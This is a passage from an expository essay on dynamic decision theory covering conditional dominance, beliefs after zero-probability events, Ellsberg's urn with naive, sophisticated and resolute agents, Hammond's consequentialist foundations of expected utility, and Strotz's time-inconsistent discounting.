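Another approach is to look for dominance at each choice point separately. Shimoji and Watson (1998) developed it for games in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, where the other players' complete plans replace the states. Chen and Micali (2013) restate the definition in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*. A plan is conditionally dominated if, at some choice point that the plan allows, another plan or mixture of plans that also allows this point has a strictly higher payoff in every state compatible with reaching it.

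*Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) gives an example in which Rowena's first move decides whether Colin will have two actions or three. If he has the third action, no belief about what Rowena does next would justify either of the other two. A plan in which Colin never takes the third action is strictly dominated once he has it, but not at the start, because Rowena may never make that action available.

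Every conditionally dominated plan is also dominated in the ordinary sense, which allows ties. If the agent switches to the better continuation at the point in question and otherwise keeps to its plan, it gains in every state that leads there and loses in none. Some dominated plans, however, are not conditionally dominated. In the earlier example with rain and sun, an action paying (10, 0) is dominated by the bet on rain, which pays (10, 1). It is not conditionally dominated, because the two tie in rain and the agent observes nothing that would rule rain out.

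Neither kind of dominance detects the mistake in "Out, and B if ever In", because even conditional dominance applies only at points the plan can reach, and this plan never reaches the second choice. To detect the mistake, we have to place the agent at that choice regardless of its plan and compare its options from there. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, call a plan sequentially optimal if it is best at every point, given the agent's beliefs there, and weakly sequentially optimal if it is best at every point it can reach. "Out, and B if ever In" can meet only the weaker standard.

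### Beliefs after events of probability zero

Both standards require a belief at each point they cover. In the example, the belief at the second choice is the prior, because the agent learns nothing about the state by arriving there. Beliefs are harder to specify after an observation the agent assigned probability zero.

Suppose a walker is certain that tomorrow will be dry and then learns that it will be wet. Bayes' rule divides the prior probability of each kind of wet weather by the prior probability of wet weather, which here means dividing zero by zero. The walker needs a new belief, and the prior does not determine it.

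A conditional probability system supplies such beliefs in advance. For every event C that the agent might learn, it contains a probability distribution μ(· | C) that gives C probability one. These distributions must satisfy the chain rule: whenever E is part of D and D is part of C,

μ(E | C) = μ(E | D) · μ(D | C).

If μ(D | C) is positive, we can divide by it to get Bayes' rule. If it is zero, both sides of the equation are zero, so the equation does not restrict the beliefs given D.

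Conditional on the day not being dry, the walker's system might give drizzle a probability of 0.6, a storm 0.3 and snow 0.1. If the walker also learns that it will not drizzle, the chain rule gives probabilities of 0.75 for a storm and 0.25 for snow. Bayes' rule thus applies again after the surprise. An ordinary prior of 1 − ε for dry weather, 0.6ε for drizzle, 0.3ε for a storm and 0.1ε for snow gives the same conditional beliefs for every positive ε. Battigalli and colleagues note that systems covering every possible event are exactly the limits of such strictly positive priors, which connects them with Selten's small errors.

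A conditional probability system also rules out the plan of the earlier walker, who was certain of dry weather and planned to ignore a perfectly accurate forecast of rain. After that forecast, the walker must assign probability one to rain, so taking the coat is better.

### Pearce's lemma

David Pearce showed in 1984 that, in a finite game, an action is a best reply to some belief about the other players exactly when no other action or mixture strictly dominates it. *Rationalizability* (Dean, 2017) gives an example with three actions that pay (2, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 2). Like the safe action beside the bets on rain and sun, the middle action is never a best reply, and an even mixture of the other two strictly dominates it.

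The lemma has a second version for ordinary dominance. An action is undominated exactly when it is a best reply to a belief that assigns positive probability to every combination of the other players' actions. This is the finite complete class theorem with opponents in place of nature. If there are several opponents, the result requires allowing beliefs in which their choices are correlated.

In sequential games, a plan is not conditionally dominated exactly when there is a conditional probability system under which it is best at every point it allows play to reach. This is the first-round case of a more general result by Shimoji and Watson, in which players repeatedly eliminate conditionally dominated plans as they reason about one another.

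### When only the ranking of outcomes is known

These results take the agent's utilities as given. *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) assumes only that an observer knows how the agent ranks the outcomes. The observer cannot tell whether the agent prefers a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes to an outcome in between, so a suitable notion of dominance cannot use mixtures.

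Guarino builds on Tilman Börgers's notion of B-dominance. A plan is B-dominated if, for every non-empty set of states, some other plan does at least as well in every state in the set and better in at least one. The better plan can differ from one set to another. A plan is conditionally B-dominated if it is B-dominated at some point it allows, counting only the plans that also allow that point and the states compatible with reaching it.

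In one of Guarino's examples, Ann can stay out or go in. If she goes in, she chooses among three actions while Bob chooses left or right. The table gives her payoffs, and only their order matters.

| Ann's plan | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 0 |
| In, then top | 3 | 0 |
| In, then middle | 0 | 3 |
| In, then bottom | 1 | 1 |

Staying out is B-dominated, because going in and choosing bottom is better whatever Bob does. Bottom is not B-dominated, because although top is better if Bob goes left and middle is better if he goes right, neither does at least as well as bottom in both cases. If the numbers were utilities, tossing a coin between top and middle would be worth 1.5 and would strictly dominate bottom. But Ann's ranking is also consistent with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for the three outcomes, which make bottom her best choice when Bob is equally likely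 to go left or right.

Guarino's complete class theorem generalises this. A plan is not conditionally B-dominated exactly when some utility function that respects the ranking and some conditional probability system together make it best at every point it allows.

The theorem has a short proof for a single choice with one opponent. If a plan is B-dominated, then for any belief there is another plan that is at least as good in every state with positive probability and better in at least one. That plan therefore has higher expected utility under every utility function that respects the ranking.

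Conversely, suppose there is a set of states on which no other plan has this advantage. Let N be the total number of states, or 2 if there is only one. Let the best outcome have a loss of 1, the next best N, the one after that N², and so on. We can then choose probabilities for the states in the set so that each contributes the same amount c to the plan's expected loss, which is therefore at most Nc. Any other plan that is not equally good in all these states is worse in at least one of them, and that state alone contributes at least Nc to its expected loss. So no other plan has a lower expected loss. In Ann's case the losses are 1, 2 and 4, and at even odds bottom has an expected loss of 2, against 2.5 for top or middle.

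The same utility function works at later points. If the first belief gives an observation positive probability, the plan stays optimal after updating by Bayes' rule. If that probability is zero, we can repeat the construction with the states that remain.

Guarino suggests using the theorem in experiments where participants state in advance what they would do at every point. The experimenter could test whether their plans are rational without assuming anything about their attitudes to risk. The test is lenient, however, because it allows any utility function that fits the ranking. The safe action paying (2, 2) passes, for example, even though a coin toss between the bets on rain and sun dominated it.

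The theorem also implies nothing about B. Guarino treats plans that differ only at points they never reach as a single strategy, so "Out, and A if ever In" and "Out, and B if ever In" count as the same.

### Different kinds of belief system

Battigalli and colleagues ask whether it matters how tightly an agent's beliefs at different points fit together. They compare three kinds of belief system, each stricter than the one before:

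- *Forward consistent*: the chain rule holds between any point and the later points on the same path.
- *Standard*: beliefs come from a conditional probability system over what the agent can learn about the others. The same information about them therefore leads to the same belief, whatever the agent itself has done.
- *Completely consistent*: the conditional probability system covers every possible event, including events the agent could never learn about in the game.

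In one of their examples, Isa chooses one of the pairs ab, bc and ac, while Joe chooses a, b, c or a fourth option, t. If Joe's choice is in her pair, she learns this, but not which of the two he chose. Isa is initially certain that Joe will choose t. If she learned that his choice was in her pair, she would think a more likely than b after choosing ab, b more likely than c after choosing bc, and c more likely than a after choosing ac. A standard system allows these beliefs, because none of the three observations contains another. A completely consistent system does not, because it includes a single belief about a, b and c together, and under that belief a cannot be more likely than b, b more likely than c, and c more likely than a.

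Isa's behaviour never reveals the circle, because any plan of hers leads to at most one of the three observations. Battigalli and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a plan is best at every point it allows under some forward consistent system, it is also best at those points under some completely consistent system. This is because any two observations a plan can lead to are either nested or mutually exclusive, so beliefs about them can always be extended to a complete system. The plans that survive when players also reason about each other's rationality are also the same under all three kinds of system.

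The equivalence concerns which plans some belief system can justify, not which plans are best under a given one. In another example from Battigalli and colleagues, two plans tie for best under a forward consistent system, but no standard system has exactly those two as its best plans. They also warn that the choice of belief system may affect predictions when a model restricts the players' beliefs in other ways.

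### Whether off-plan choices matter

One answer is that an agent that always follows its plan has no reason to care about its off-plan choices, since they change nothing in any state. Battigalli and colleagues show that a plan that is weakly sequentially optimal under forward consistent beliefs can always be made sequentially optimal by changing only what it prescribes off-plan. In the example, this means replacing B with A. The agent may not need off-plan instructions at all. It could instead plan only for what it considers possible, then form a new belief and a new plan if something surprises it.

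Siniscalchi (2018) explains that a player may keep to a predicted course because of what others would do if the player left it, and that such a threat must be credible. This is consistent with the answer above, because the point at which someone would carry out a threat is usually not off-plan for that person. A firm that plans a price war if a rival enters the market may never have to fight one, but the rival can choose to enter. The firm's plan allows that point, so conditional dominance tests the choice there. Only the firm's own choices could take it to one of its off-plan points, so other players do not need to predict what it would do there.

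The opposite answer is that off-plan choices matter, because the agent may use them to form its plan. Suppose it thinks the first state has probability 0.9. Going in and choosing A is then worth 2.7, compared with 2 for staying out. But an agent that folds the tree back while expecting to choose B values going in at only 0.8, so it stays out. It never chooses B, but expecting to do so lowers its expected payoff by 0.7. The off-plan instruction does harm only because the agent bases its first choice on it as a prediction. An agent that compared whole plans at the start would avoid the loss, because "In, then A" would be among them.

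## Dynamic consistency as an argument for expected utility

Some decision theorists argue that only an agent that maximises expected utility can always want to continue with the plan it thought best at the start. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, counts this property, called dynamic consistency, among the main challenges to theories that depart from expected utility. Much of the debate concerns an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

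### The Ellsberg urn as a tree

The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays 90. The state is the number of black balls, B, which can be anything from 0 to 60.

| Bet | Expected payoff with B black balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | B | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 90 − B | 30 |
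| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires black to be more probable than red, since yellow wins either way.

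An agent that maximises its worst-case expectation has both preferences. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard form in 1989. The agent has a set of priors instead of a single prior, calculates a bet's expected payoff under each, and judges the bet by the lowest. Here the set contains every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3.

Now suppose the agent bets in stages. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives 90 at once. Otherwise it learns only that the ball is not yellow, and then bets on red or black. A plan to bet on red is therefore a bet on "red or yellow", and a plan to bet on black is a bet on "black or yellow". At the start, the agent prefers the plan to bet on black, which it values at 60, to the plan to bet on red, which it values at 30.

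When the agent hears "not yellow", the obvious way to revise its set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one. The probability of red becomes 30/(30 + B), which can be anything from 1/3 to 1. A bet on red is now worth at least 30, while a bet on black may be worth nothing, so the agent wants to bet on red.

This change of mind does not by itself lead to a dominated plan. The agent ends up with "red or yellow", which has an expected payoff above 60 if there are fewer than 30 black balls and below 60 if there are more, so neither plan dominates the other.

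### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose the agent can pay 1 before the draw to lock in the bet on black. Whether it pays depends on how it handles its coming change of mind.

A naive agent expects to bet on black anyway, so it doesn't pay, and then it bets on red. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would bet on red if it didn't pay, so it compares 59 with 30 and pays. A resolute agent doesn't pay either, but it bets on black as planned, even though it would choose red if it faced that choice afresh.

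Only the sophisticated agent ends up with a dominated plan. Paying for the lock gives it 59 in every state, while betting on black without paying would give 60. Inconsistency alone is therefore not dominated behaviour, but paying to avoid it is. (An agent that never has a motive to bind or alter its later self in this way is sometimes called reflectively stable.)

The naive agent avoids a loss in this example but can suffer one in others. Suppose it can buy insurance, at a price of 1, that pays 6 if it bets on black and the ball is red. For an agent that will bet on black, the insurance adds 6 × 1/3 − 1 = 1 to the expected payoff in every state, so the naive agent buys it. After hearing "not yellow", it bets on red, so the insurance cannot pay out. The same bet without the insurance would have been better in every state. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, does not count naive choice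 as rational because it can lead to strictly dominated choices.

### Three premises

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences runs into trouble only if it also accepts three ideas that people often run together:

- *Dynamic consistency*: when the agent reaches a choice point, it still wants to do what its best plan prescribed there.
- *Forward-looking choice*: the agent's preferences at a choice point depend only on what can still happen from there.
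- *Tree indifference*: if two trees offer plans with the same payoffs in every state, the agent ranks those plans in the same way in both.

Siniscalchi calls forward-looking choice "consequentialism" and tree indifference "reduction".

Together, these ideas rule out Ellsberg's preferences however the agent updates. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the two plans amount to plain bets on red and on black, so by tree indifference the agent plans to bet on red. By dynamic consistency, it still wants to bet on red after hearing "not yellow". If a yellow ball pays 90 instead, the possible outcomes after "not yellow" are the same, so a forward-looking agent still wants to bet on red at that point. Dynamic consistency then requires that it planned to bet on red. By tree indifference, it also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" in a single choice, which contradicts Ellsberg's second preference.

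An agent can keep Ellsberg's preferences by giving up any one of the three. The worst-case agent that updates each prior separately gives up dynamic consistency. The resolute agent gives up forward-looking choice, since its bet after "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid. An agent can also give up tree indifference, the least discussed of the three, by changing its set of priors to suit the tree.

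### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond extended this kind of reasoning from one urn to every finite tree. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts with a rule for behaviour, which specifies the acceptable actions at each choice point of each tree and always accepts at least one. The argument has three premises:

1. The rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences. Such trees may contain chance events with known positive probabilities and events with no known probability.
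2. Behaviour at a choice point is the same whether the rest of the tree from there stands alone or belongs to a larger tree.
3. Only consequences count. If two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.

Hammond calls the second premise consistency and the third consequentialism. The names are confusing because other writers use "consequentialism" to mean forward-looking choice, which is closer to Hammond's consistency. His consequentialism is a form of tree indifference that applies to what the agent ends up with.

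The premises imply that the agent ranks all options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Suppose that a is acceptable from some set of options that also contains b. We can build a tree in which the agent either takes one of the other options at once or moves on to a choice between a and b. The tree offers the same options as the set, so by the third premise the agent may move on and then choose a. By the second premise, a is also acceptable when a and b are the only options. If b is acceptable in that choice too, the agent may move on and choose b instead, so b is acceptable from the whole set.

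To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose a is acceptable against b, and b against c. When all three are available, at least one must be acceptable. If c is acceptable from the three, so is b, and if b is, so is a. Therefore a is acceptable from the three, and so it is acceptable against c alone.

Next, take a tree in which chance leads with probability α to a choice between two lotteries, λ and μ, and otherwise to a fixed lottery ν. By the second premise, the agent chooses between λ and μ as if the rest of the tree did not exist. By the third, it must choose in the same way if someone offers it the two compound lotteries directly. It follows that

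λ is at least as good as μ exactly when αλ + (1 − α)ν is at least as good as αμ + (1 − α)ν.

This is the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If an event with no known probability replaces the chance move, the same argument gives Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts does not depend on the outcomes they share. Ellsberg's preferences violate this principle because they change with the payoff that both bets give on yellow.

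If the agent's behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities in the tree, it maximises the expected value of some utility function. To derive probabilities for the states as well, Hammond needs further assumptions, chiefly that the agent's preferences between lotteries do not depend on the state.

Hammond's argument derives utilities, which the complete class theorem takes as given. The derivation applies only to an agent whose behaviour is already settled for every finite decision tree, including trees it will never face.

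Like the prior in the complete class theorem, the ranking only describes behaviour. In the comments on Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), a summary of the theorem that shares the original paper's title, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the result does not show that an agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates. Suppose an agent cannot compare two options and finds both acceptable. Under the theorem, the two options count as equally good, so the ranking does not distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

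In Hammond's view, the dynamic consistency argument puts the burden on critics of expected utility to explain how their alternatives would handle a series of choices. He writes in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* that the argument does not really justify maximising expected utility.

### Chance events with zero probability

The theorem allows only positive probabilities at chance events. Hammond notes that without this restriction, the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries. If α is zero in the tree above, the agent receives ν for certain, whatever it would have chosen between λ and μ. If only consequences count, either choice is then acceptable as part of a plan for the whole tree. By the second premise, either is also acceptable on its own, so λ and μ are equally good. The same argument applies to every other pair of lotteries.

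This step treats any two plans with the same consequences as equally acceptable. Huntley and Troffaes point out that Hammond's informal account of consequentialism requires this, but that the definition he uses in his proofs is weaker. Under the strong version, the problem resembles the one at off-plan points, where a choice doesn't affect the plan's payoffs.

One can leave out events with zero probability when analyzing a single agent's decisions, but not as easily in game theory, because an equilibrium can depend on how players would respond to a move that has probability zero. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* therefore replaces zero probabilities with positive infinitesimals. The three premises still imply a ranking that satisfies independence.

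Two further assumptions then lead back to a form of expected utility. The first is continuity for trees with ordinary probabilities. The second is that changing ordinary probabilities to infinitesimally different ones can only narrow the agent's set of acceptable choices. The agent then compares lotteries by the ordinary part of their expected utility and uses the infinitesimal parts to break ties. Infinitesimal priors play much the same role in the exact version of the complete class theorem by Duanmu and colleagues.

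### The argument from regret

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates the theorem in terms of regret, an idea that comes from an example of Leonard Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the difference seems trifling. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. The regret concerns a mistake he could have foreseen, not bad luck.

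In this version, the agent has preferences between pairs of options, given each event it might learn of. Hammond calls these preferences prerational if there is some rule for behaviour under which, at every point of every finite tree, the agent's behaviour from there on leads to exactly the results it would choose from all those still feasible. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle.

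Hammond also separates planned from actual behaviour. An agent may make a new plan at every choice point, so only the first step of each plan affects what it does. Hammond accepts that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent, but considers this irrelevant because actual behaviour, as he defines it, is always consistent. By that definition even the worst-case agent is consistent, since it bets on red after "not yellow" whether or not this choice is part of a larger tree. Its preferences are not prerational, because it ends up with "red or yellow" when "black or yellow", which it prefers, was feasible.

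The resolute agent always ends up with the result it preferred at the start, but its preferences are not prerational either, because whether it bets on red or black after learning "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid. Under Hammond's definition, the choice may depend only on the event the agent has learned and on what is still feasible. Forward-looking choice is therefore part of the definition of what an agent should regret, so someone who rejects forward-looking choice need not accept the conclusion.

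Prerational preferences do not have to fit expected utility. Suppose an agent faces lotteries over three consequences, a, b and c, and always prefers the lottery with the lower probability of c, using the probability of a only to break ties. This ranking satisfies independence but violates continuity. No single utility function represents it, because no increase in the probability of a can make up for even a tiny increase in the probability of c.

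With continuity, and at least three consequences that the agent ranks differently in each state, there is a function v such that the agent maximises

Σ λₛ(y) · v(s, y),

where the sum runs over states s and consequences y, and λₛ(y) is the probability of y in state s. The function v combines the probability of a state with the value of what happens there. The weights in the complete class theorem have the same ambiguity, since they also reflect the scale of the payoffs. Hammond resolves it by assuming that the agent ranks lotteries in the same way in every state. Then v(s, y) = αₛ + ρₛ · u(y) for a single utility function u and positive numbers ρₛ, and the probability of state s is ρₛ divided by the sum of all these numbers. The result excludes zero probabilities for states as well as for chance events.

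### Carrying out the plan regardless

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to Huntley and Troffaes, he divides the agreement between a tree and its parts into two conditions, dynamic consistency and separability. An agent satisfies separability by treating the rest of a tree as if it were a new problem. A resolute agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up separability.

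The case for resolute choice is practical. In the urn tree, the resolute agent gets 60 in every state and the sophisticated agent gets 59. The resolute agent is still ahead after "not yellow", because both agents then hold a bet on black but the sophisticated agent has paid 1 for it. So at both stages, an agent that can keep to a plan does better than one that has to buy a lock. An agent that abandons any plan that no longer looks attractive cannot carry out some good plans.

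Resolute choice is hard to justify once the agent reaches the choice point, because the agent can still bet on red there and would want to if it forgot the plan. The fact that a sophisticated agent has done worse doesn't give it a reason to bet on black now. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the agent's preferences at that point should take the plan into account, and that the bet on red looks better only if one assumes forward-looking choice. Mark Machina rejected the same assumption in 1989 for choices with known probabilities. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) mentions a different motive for giving it up: policy makers, for example in health care, may care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

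Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules, which can depend on the original plan, make the reply precise. In the urn tree, an agent that planned to bet on black could set aside every composition with fewer than 15 black balls when it learns "not yellow". The probability of red is then at most 2/3, so both bets are worth 30 in the worst case and the agent is willing to carry out its plan. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and it could keep all the compositions and still prefer that bet.

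Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They illustrate the problem with a sunk cost. In our urn, suppose the agent can pay a fee before the draw to receive 90 if the ball is yellow. Its best plan after "not yellow" is to bet on black if it paid and on red if it didn't. A dynamically consistent agent's bet therefore depends on whether it paid, even though the fee is gone, the yellow prize is no longer possible, and the urn and the remaining bets are the same.

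Siniscalchi replies that the proposal explicitly allows preferences to depend on past actions and plans, so pointing out that they do is no objection. He still shares some of the critics' misgivings. The fee doesn't change the bet. The agent bets on black because this, together with the yellow prize, would have given it known odds. Once yellow is ruled out, the odds of the bet on black are unknown again. The agent has to care about protection it would have had in a case that did not happen, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks only the remaining possibilities matter.

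### Fitting the priors to the tree

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep forward-looking choice and restrict which sets of priors an agent may have. Each set must contain every combination of the probabilities the agent allows for what it will learn next and the probabilities it allows after learning it. They call such sets rectangular.

In the urn tree, the probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red after "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1. The original set of priors links the two, so if there are no yellow balls, there must be 60 black ones and the probability of red is 1/3. A rectangular set drops this link, so it also includes a prior that gives yellow probability 0 and red probability 1. Under that prior, planning to bet on black is worth nothing, while planning to bet on red is worth at least 30 under every prior in the set. The agent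 therefore plans to bet on red, does so, and has no reason to pay for a lock.

But the agent has to ignore its knowledge that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red, since the new set allows probabilities for red from 1/9 to 1. The set also reverses the preference for "black or yellow". If the agent uses this set everywhere, it gives up one of Ellsberg's preferences. If it uses the set only in this tree, it ranks the same two plans differently there than when it faces a single choice, which violates tree indifference. Siniscalchi describes the approach as the most popular in applications, but notes that it necessarily restricts the attitudes to unknown odds that a model can represent.

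### Planning around the inconsistency

Siniscalchi proposes keeping forward-looking choice, accepting that the agent may be dynamically inconsistent, and having it plan around its later choices as a sophisticated agent does. This seems open to the objection that the agent pays 1 for a dominated plan.

His defence depends on what it means to prefer one plan to another. The plan "bet on black after 'not yellow'" is equivalent to a tree with only one option at each point, so an agent that prefers this plan would choose it if it could commit to it. In the actual tree it cannot commit, because it will make the later choice only when it reaches that point. On this view, "don't pay, then bet on black" is not available to the sophisticated agent, and the fee of 1 buys it a commitment it would otherwise lack.

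Whether the agent has violated dominance depends on which plans count as available. Under the complete class theorem, every plan the tree permits is available. In the urn tree, only the agent's own later preference prevents a bet on black. If we treat that preference as a constraint, the agent has chosen the best plan available to it, but if we treat it as part of how the agent chooses, then its way of choosing leaves it 1 worse off in every state.

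Instead of buying a lock, the agent could pay not to hear whether the ball is yellow before it bets. It would then choose "black or yellow", as it wanted to from the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard such an aversion to free information as absurd. Siniscalchi separates the effect of the information from the effect of being unable to commit. Information can't hurt an agent that can commit, because it can commit to ignoring what it learns, but an agent that can't commit may lose more from its later choice than it gains from the information. In this tree, the announcement makes no new plan possible, so it is worth nothing in itself, and the lack of commitment costs the agent 30.

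The dispute also concerns the standard of rationality. Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt a criterion from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the agent does not regret it after hearing the analysis explained. People who judge an event less likely than one of its own special cases usually recognise the error when someone points it out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect an agent with Ellsberg's preferences to be similarly embarrassed once it sees where those preferences lead in a series of choices. They suggest that the preferences come from a habit that works well when an opponent can rig the odds but that people misapply to an urn nobody can tamper with.

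Siniscalchi accepts the criterion but draws the opposite conclusion. An agent might think carefully about its inconsistent preferences and decide that they are its true preferences. He argues that critics who still object are expressing their own preferences. If so, the criterion cannot show that everyone should maximise expected utility, because different agents may react differently to the same analysis.

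### Dominance without forward-looking choice

A forward-looking agent can sometimes follow a dominated plan even when nobody offers it a lock. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet the agent holds. On heads it holds a bet on black and can pay 1 to exchange it for a bet on red. On tails it holds "red or yellow" and can pay 1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". Once the coin has landed, the forward-looking worst-case agent always pays, because exchanging raises its worst-case expected payoff from 0 to 29 on heads and from 30 to 59 on tails. Its expected payoff before the toss is (29 + 59)/2 = 44 in every state. Never exchanging would give it (B + 90 − B)/2 = 45 in every state, so its plan is dominated.

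A resolute agent would notice this before the toss and keep both bets. More generally, in any finite tree that it foresees, a resolute agent can choose an undominated plan from those with the best worst case and carry it out. Such a plan always exists, because a plan that dominates another has at least as good a worst case. An argument that rules out only dominated plans therefore does not rule out this agent's plan.

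By the complete class theorem, each of the agent's plans is also Bayes-optimal under some full-support prior, but the prior can differ from tree to tree. In one problem, the agent chooses between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow" that also pays a bonus of 5 whatever the ball. The worst cases are 60 and 35, so it takes "black or yellow". An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if it expected at least 35 black balls. In another problem, the agent chooses between red and black, with the same bonus added to black. The worst cases are 30 and 5, so it bets on red. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if it expected at most 25 black balls, so no single prior fits both choices.

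If both problems were parts of one tree, a single prior would have to justify the agent's whole plan, and the agent might have to choose differently in one of them. Dominance therefore gives a prior for each tree. Getting one prior for all trees requires a premise that connects the agent's choices in different trees. In Hammond's theorem, that premise is forward-looking choice. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the conditions behind expected utility with series of trades that leave anyone who violates them worse off. He too assumes that the parts of a tree an agent can no longer reach do not affect which options are rational, a principle he calls decision-tree separability.

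Schwarz (2022), in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, raises a different problem for such arguments, which usually involve trees where the same outcome occurs in several places. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares about fairness or keeping its word, then an outcome may reveal which choices led to it. The same outcome then cannot occur after different choices, so some of the trees the argument needs are impossible. This also threatens Hammond's first premise, that the rule covers every finite tree. Including more in the consequences makes it more plausible that only they count, but less plausible that they could occur anywhere in a tree.

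Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. If a rule leads such an agent to an avoidable loss, it is a bad rule for that agent and so cannot be the correct rule for agents in general. He admits that this argument has gaps. It is not obvious that an agent that violates expected utility must also violate the conditions on preferences that the money pumps exploit. And even if expected utility were the right rule for choosing between lotteries over money, we would have to justify extending it to other choices by arguing that it is the simplest rule that passes the test. A further gap is that a resolute worst-case agent that cares only about money can avoid every such loss in the trees it foresees, so the test excludes its rule only if we also assume forward-looking choice.

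## Preferences that change over time

The agent with Ellsberg's preferences changed its mind about a bet, but it always valued the prize the same way. People also change how much they want the outcomes themselves, and they often foresee the change.

The complete class theorem does not cover preferences that change over time. It assumes a single payoff function u, which gives each plan one expected payoff in each state. If the agent uses one payoff function when it plans and another when it acts, each plan has two expected payoffs in each state, and one plan can dominate another under the first function but be dominated by it under the second. The theorem still applies to each function separately, so a plan that is undominated under the first function maximises that function's expected value for some prior. But the agent may not want to carry the plan out. The proof that a plan remains best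 along the way used the same function for the whole plan and its later parts, so it does not apply here.

### Strotz's problem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who has a fixed stock to consume over time and faces no uncertainty. At time τ, this person values a consumption plan C at

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt,

where u(C(t), t) is the utility of consuming the amount C(t) at time t. The discount function λ weights each moment by its distance from the present. The calendar date can matter too, through u. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and this reason does not change as the day approaches. A weight that depends on distance does change.

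The best plan equalises discounted marginal utility, so a little more consumption would add the same discounted utility at every date. When the person reconsiders the plan later, the discount weights on the remaining dates have changed. The old plan is still best if their relative weights are the same as before. Strotz shows that the relative weights always stay the same only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that the person discounts the future at a constant rate. For such a person, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957. With any other discount function, the person will generally abandon the plan.

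Strotz suspected that most people start out giving too much weight to whatever is close in time, like those who resolve to begin saving next month. Strotz called someone who fails to notice the problem a spendthrift, which is a naive agent in the sense of the last section. Someone who notices is sophisticated, and can either bind their later self or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz himself had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he lost. He thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and that they will also pay to keep their options open for the same reason.

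### Ten on day 10 or fifteen on day 11

Suppose an agent can receive 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11, and it halves the value of any payment not due today. On day 0, it can also accept a lock that forces it to wait for the later payment but reduces that payment to 14.

| Plan | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 10 on day 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait for 15 without a lock | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Accept the lock and get 14 | 7 | 7 |

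On day 0 the agent plans to wait, but on day 10 it would rather take the payment of 10. By contrast, an agent that discounts by 10 per cent a day wants to wait on both days, because on day 10 it values the two payments at 10 and 13.5, and on day 0 it values both lower by the same factor.

A naive agent sees no need for the lock and ends up taking the 10. A sophisticated agent predicts this and accepts the lock, because it values the outcome at 7 with the lock and 5 without it. It would accept any lock that left it more than 10. A resolute agent waits without a lock and gets 15.

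The sophisticated agent does worse than the resolute one by both valuations, getting 7 instead of 7.5. The naive agent does worse by the day-0 valuation but better by the day-10 valuation. But a different offer can leave the naive agent worse off by both valuations. Suppose that on day 0 it can raise the later payment from 15 to 17 by reducing the earlier one from 10 to 9. It accepts because it expects to wait and values the 17 at 8.5. On day 10 it takes the 9, since waiting is still worth only 8.5. It would have done better by either valuation to refuse the offer and take the 10.

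### Whether the locked plan is dominated

We can treat the agent at each time as a separate self with its own valuation. One plan dominates another across selves if it is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. The day-0 and day-10 selves would both rather wait for 15 without a lock than accept the lock and get 14. But without the lock, the day-0 self cannot make the day-10 self wait, so it is unclear whether the locked plan counts as dominated.

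One answer is that it does not. Strotz argues that the prospect of disobeying a plan limits which plans a person can attain, just as a budget does. On day 0, the agent can decide whether to accept the lock, but not what it will do on day 10 without it. Its available options are therefore worth (7, 7) and (5, 10) to the two selves, and neither dominates the other.

The other answer is that the locked plan is dominated because, as in the urn tree, only the agent's own later preference prevents it from following the better plan. If an agent's way of choosing leads to a result that all its selves find worse than another it could have reached by its own actions, that way of choosing is flawed, even if no single choice was a mistake.

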